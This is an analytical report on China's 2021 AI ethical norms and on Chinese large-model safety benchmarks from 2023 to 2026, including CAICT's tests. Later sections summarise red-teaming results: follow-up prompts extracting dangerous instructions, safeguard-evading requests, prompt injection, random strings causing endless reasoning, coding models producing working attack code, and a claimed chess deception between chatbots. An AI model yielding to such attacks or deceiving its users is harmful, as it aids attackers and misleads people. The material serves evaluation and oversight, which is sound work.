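The MOST committee released *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. This is the same committee that wrote the eight principles, though CSET's translators call it the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee. The norms have 25 articles, with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

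Several of the requirements would change what a company does. Under the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), available in full in English in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, suppliers must tell customers when a product uses AI and give them an easy way to leave the "AI mode". They should also prepare emergency procedures and plans for compensating people. Article 7 forbids managers from misusing their power to infringe people's legal rights. It covers officials too, because the committee's definition of management includes making policies and laws. The 2018 white paper had raised a similar worry about government departments.

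AGORA lists the norms as proposed and not yet enacted, although Article 25 puts them into effect on publication. CSET noted that the committee had neither specified how the norms would be enforced nor mentioned any punishment. Article 24 leaves more detailed rules to government departments, companies and universities.

The two English versions differ on an important point. In CSET's translation, people have the right to "terminate" an AI system's operation at any time, and AI must always be "under human control". The other version, from Zeng's own research centre and reproduced by AGORA, has "suspend" and "meaningful human control". The latter is a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it means more than having a person nominally in charge. Someone who read only that version might think the committee had taken a side in the debate. In the same translation, researchers must carry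 out "self-censorship", where the context calls for something like "self-review".

ChinAI does not seem to have covered the norms either, as no issue on them can be found. More detailed rules took several years. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports on a pilot guideline on AI ethics review from the industry ministry and nine other government departments. CSET had translated an earlier draft, which Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* summarises. Under the draft, review committees would normally review approved projects again at least once a year, and at least every six months if the projects also need a second review by experts. Emergency reviews would normally take no more than 72 hours. An inspector can check whether a company has met deadlines like these, but could seldom have checked whether it had followed the 2019 principles.

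### Long-term risk in the four documents

All four documents contain material relevant to the long-term risk from advanced AI, but some name that risk much more openly than others.

| Document | How it refers to advanced AI | What the drafters want |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence" | Continuous research on potential risks, and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial |
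| Eight governance principles, June 2019 | "increasingly advanced AI" | Research to anticipate "potential future risks" |
| Trustworthy AI white paper, July 2021 | "artificial general intelligence" | Early research on trustworthy AGI |
| Ethical norms, September 2021 | No reference to AGI or superintelligence | Human control, risk monitoring and early warning |

Both passages from 2019 begin with research on future risks and end with the hope that AI will always benefit society, but the second doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The MOST committee certainly knew about them, since Zeng had just led the drafting of the BAAI text and Huang had written about machine superintelligence years before. Perhaps a ministry's committee did not want to imply that superintelligence was possible, which many Chinese scholars doubted. The second passage's broader phrase also has the advantage of covering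 systems that are dangerous without being general, such as one good only at designing viruses.

The white paper recommends starting early on research into how to make AGI trustworthy, though CSET's summary mentions a "cautious approach" to AGI research, which might suggest slowing down. Its recommendation is closer to the plan by Liu, Zhang and colleagues to prepare for strong AI than to Zhou's advice to stay away from it.

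In the ethical norms, the committee kept "agile governance" as a heading but dropped the sentence about advanced AI that had appeared under it in 2019. The closest replacement is Article 8, where the committee asks managers for "bottom-line thinking", a common official phrase for preparing for the worst case, and for an early-warning system. Elsewhere the committee tells people not to underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks.

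The right to stop a system at any time is the most concrete safeguard in the four documents. The committee probably had ordinary services in mind, since the same passage lets people refuse a service that uses AI. The right would offer little protection against the kind of machine Zhao feared, which might prevent anyone from exercising it.

The committee wrote the norms to put its 2019 principles into practice, and those principles already called for research on the risks of more advanced AI, so these texts are not evidence that concern about superintelligence faded between 2019 and 2021. The BAAI text shows that leading Chinese universities and an alliance of major technology companies were willing to endorse a public call for research on the risks of superintelligence in 2019. They did not go as far as Zhou, and they set no conditions under which work on superintelligence should stop.

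## Company reports and safety tests for large models, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Ding reported that the Chinese government had just approved the public release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from eight laboratories. The most popular, Baidu's Ernie Bot, answered more than 33 million questions in its first 24 hours. The 2019 principles were little help in judging whether a particular chatbot was safe. Ding's later issues on safety draw mostly on reports by companies and think tanks, and on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for comparing models.

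### The Tencent report and the dispute over value alignment

In January 2024 Tencent Research Institute, the company's think tank, published a report on the security and ethics of large models. ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) lists the co-authors as a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University, Tencent's Zhuque lab and the team behind Tencent's large model, Hunyuan. The Hunyuan team knew the technology well but also had an interest in defending its own product.

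On security, the report covers how to protect a model's source code and development environment, according to Anderson (2024) in *Tencent Report*. It also highlights a list of ten critical weaknesses in language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international group of software security specialists. On ethics, the report focuses mainly on value alignment, which Ding (2024) covers in the second of his two issues on the report, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*.

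The usual alignment method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the scores, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. In another method, which the American company Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and train the model to revise its answers to fit them.

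Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, rejected both methods in a 2026 essay. He defended value alignment two years earlier but now calls it "a pseudo-concept". Zilan Qian, who writes her own newsletter, published the English version, which was translated by AI and includes her notes.

Wang's first argument is that values cannot be defined well enough to copy into a machine. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, security and other ultimate values conflict and have no common measure. Human feedback reduces such conflicts to scores. Wang's second argument is that "humanity" has never chosen anyone to speak for it, so a few companies on the American West Coast are "ghostwriting" its values. His third is that people and models influence each other. He cites a study of 4,200 long-term AI users whose ideas of good writing converged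 over 18 months toward the style that developers had trained into the models.

He concludes that alignment is mostly theatre that calms the public and gives investors a story about compliance. He would replace it with ongoing deliberation among the people affected about what AI should do. Companies would have to disclose who drafted their alignment documents, who took part, how they settle conflicts and how much they spend on alignment.

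Wang's argument about ghostwriting is his strongest, but it fits badly with his claim that alignment is theatre. Who writes a model's values matters only if the writing changes the model. Wang's study of users depends on such a change, since they drifted towards a style that alignment had produced. Berlin's point is also less damaging than Wang thinks, because people who disagree about liberty and equality can still agree that a chatbot should not help someone write a computer virus. Wang's figures are hard to check because he names the universities behind them but not the papers. He also says nothing about who chooses the values of Chinese models, although the government's draft standard of 2024 had put breaches of "socialist core values" at the top of its list of risks.

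Qian agreed that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment is not one-way, but she thought the charge of theatre was too harsh on alignment researchers. She strongly supported Wang's advice to drop vague terms for advanced AI from public debate. She was unsure about governing only problems that people can already observe, because making policy takes time and AI moves fast.

### Scholars on frontier risk

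Frontier risks are the extreme dangers of the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. ChinAI has carried few pieces on this subject since Zhao's essay of 2018. None of the 40 podcast episodes that Ding released between August 2024 and June 2025 has a title that mentions a scholar's view of it. He tends to recommend such work instead of translating it. Below a November 2025 feature on the start-up MiniMax, he linked to papers on emergency responses to catastrophic AI risk and on managing frontier risks. In March 2026 he recommended an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor who heads an AI governance institute at a Beijing law university. As Ding summarised the interview, Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the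 government.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is the better source for named scholars' views on extreme risk. Issue 24 summarises an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou wants a "safety valve" in Chinese law that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies. He would set strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power. His proposal is more practical than Zhao's world government, though he admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. The same issue covers Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, who warns that people could remove a model's safeguards and use it to reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

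Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expects truly autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years. But according to issue 26 of *AI Safety in China*, he thinks the risk of AI misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has already risen from low to medium.

### SuperCLUE-Safety and Flames

Ding first covered a safety benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, in issue 237 in September 2023. Its developers complained that most models scored above 95% on existing Chinese safety tests, many of which used single- or multiple-choice questions. *SC-Safety* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what such tests miss. One model chose a cautious answer to a question about a dangerous experiment on the human body, but supplied instructions when the tester then asked for them.

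SuperCLUE-Safety consists of 4,912 pairs, each made up of an open question and a follow-up. The questions fall into three groups: traditional safety, such as crime and privacy; "responsible AI", such as respect for the law and social harmony; and resistance to instructions designed to get around a model's restrictions. The developers tried each question on a model and kept it if the answer was unsafe. If the answer was safe, they rewrote the question and tried again, or dropped it. In the test, an unsafe answer scores 0, a bare refusal 1, and a safe and informative answer 2, so a model cannot get full marks by refusing everything.

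Xu and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, came first. Closed models generally did better than open ones. Some Chinese models matched OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-turbo. The team suggested this was because the Chinese models had a better grasp of Chinese regulations and ethics, but did not test that explanation. Most models did somewhat worse on the follow-up questions.

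An automatic grader marked the answers, and the team compared its marks with the majority view of three people on answers from one model. The team stressed that the two marks were within one point of each other in 85% of cases. But the scale for this comparison had only three points, so in the other 15% one mark indicated a serious risk and the other indicated none. Small differences between models in the ranking may therefore mean little. A grader could also easily mistake accurate criticism for a failure on the "social harmony" questions, which are designed to draw negative answers from a model on subjects such as unemployment and inequality.

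Two months later, Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University released Flames, a test of value alignment. The developers divide value alignment into fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality, which is the kind of definition that Wang considers impossible. *Flames* (2023) covers both Chinese models and American ones such as GPT-4 and Claude. The developers published 1,000 prompts and held back the rest so that companies could not train their models on the whole test. Of the published prompts, 429 concern safety and only 46 concern legality, so an overall score would depend heavily on how testers weight the five parts.

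### CAICT's benchmark and Ding's correction

CAICT had been evaluating "trustworthy AI" since 2021. In April 2024, *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (Ding, 2024) covered CAICT's new tests of large models. Ding later recalled that the first round included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are closer to Zhao's fears than anything in SuperCLUE-Safety's three groups. IAPS notes that a CAICT report on its testing platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI might take over from humanity.

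IAPS describes one item in the tests as "appeals for rights", probably the same item that Ding translated as "appeal for power". The Chinese words for power and rights are both pronounced *quanli* and differ by one character. An appeal for rights from a chatbot is much less alarming than an appeal for power. Such a question can show what a model writes about itself, but a developer could train the model to give a modest answer without changing what it would do with real control over something.

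In June 2025, Ding revisited the three benchmarks in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* He found that the SuperCLUE group had posted about its other benchmarks every week or so but never again about the safety one, and had last added models to it in January 2024. Nobody had updated the Flames code page since December 2023. Ding acknowledged that "abandoned" was probably too harsh, because companies could still run the tests themselves, and the SuperCLUE group had since published a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

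CAICT was the exception and published new results every quarter. At the end of 2024 it tested 16 models against attacks including prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. But the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to present false statements as fact. Ding concluded that the scope of the published tests was shrinking.

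He withdrew this conclusion in March 2026. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he wrote that he had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. He was too hard on himself, since by his own account CAICT released those results in July 2025, a month after his check. He could, however, have included them in January 2026, when he repeated the claim in issue 343. The original claim was also partly right. Issue 26 of *AI Safety in China* says that CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucination and coding, which is narrower than the 2024 framework.

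### CAICT's findings in 2025

Two reports on CAICT's 2025 findings that Ding covered have confusingly similar titles but are almost certainly different. Issue 343 has the "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report", as a set of slides, and issue 351 has the "AI Safety/Security Research Report", a 40-page document from November 2025. The slides were a candidate in Ding's vote of 12 January 2026, which normally offers articles from the past week or so. Ding also presented the 40-page document as a new text after he had finished with the slides in issue 344.

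ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all 15 models tested had hallucination rates above 10%, and that the rates varied widely. These results appear in the governance slides. The rates depend on how difficult the questions were, so they do not mean that one in ten ordinary answers was false.

CAICT's slides list "value alignment lapses" among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. They also mention a chess game in which the Chinese model DeepSeek supposedly persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. Ding traced the story to a popular chess channel on YouTube. The game is weak evidence of deception, because chatbots often make illegal moves simply because they lose track of the board. Ding also checked a warning about KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool that anyone could set up in under five minutes, and found an analysis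 that called the tool technically underwhelming.

The November report contains the coding tests. CAICT examined 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Ding gave these totals, and issue 24 of *AI Safety in China* adds figures that show what they mean:

- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.
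- The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced techniques to get around their safeguards.
- When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

These failure rates are high, but the danger also depends on what the code could do. Working attack code includes both simple programs that antivirus software recognises at once and programs that could shut down a hospital's computers.

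ChinAI's issue 351 also reports findings on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In a joint test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material. Researchers at Peking University found that some harmless-looking questions, and even strings of random characters, could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could use this to waste a company's computing power.

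### What the anonymous results leave out

CAICT anonymised most of its results. It reported, for example, that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when attackers tried to induce it. The rate tripled, but without the starting figure, readers cannot tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Because CAICT did not name the model, outsiders cannot repeat the test, warn the model's users or check whether its developer fixed the problem.

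In the coding totals, 11 of the 15 models were medium or high risk. Only six of the 15 came from companies other than Alibaba, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. The totals do not show which companies made the two high-risk models, or whether those models were new products or old ones that few people still used.

ChinAI gives companies' cooperation as one reason why CAICT's benchmark has lasted, and anonymity may be necessary to secure it. But the coding models were open-source, so CAICT could have tested them without anyone's permission. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others had also pledged rigorous testing and greater transparency in December 2024, as recorded in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). CAICT also led the work on a similar text, *AI Security and Safety Commitments*, from the China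 AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association describes these commitments as industry self-regulation, but customers can hardly enforce them if they do not know which models failed.

### Loss of control as a medium-low priority

Ding picked out test results from CAICT's November publication, while issue 24 of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concentrates on how CAICT ranks risks. Concordia AI gives the report's length as 58 pages and Ding gives it as 40, so they may have worked from different files, but they report the same coding totals.

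CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence would be extremely severe, but CAICT ranks it "medium-low" because it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

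CAICT's method in effect counts the same fact twice, because an immature technology is one reason why a disaster is unlikely soon. It also ranks dangers that need years of preparation low until little time is left to prepare. On the other hand, a testing body has limited staff, and the coding models were already producing working attack code. Concordia AI was more surprised that CAICT left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, even though its president had spoken publicly about their importance. CAICT itself observed that foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones to compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

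Less than three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT moved closer to the foreign approach by releasing AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. According to issue 26 of *AI Safety in China*, it also adds tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and for particular industries such as energy and finance. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

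CAICT's test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, and Concordia AI could not tell when the frontier tests would follow. Ding offered his readers the first-quarter results in May 2026, but the next issue was about DeepSeek.
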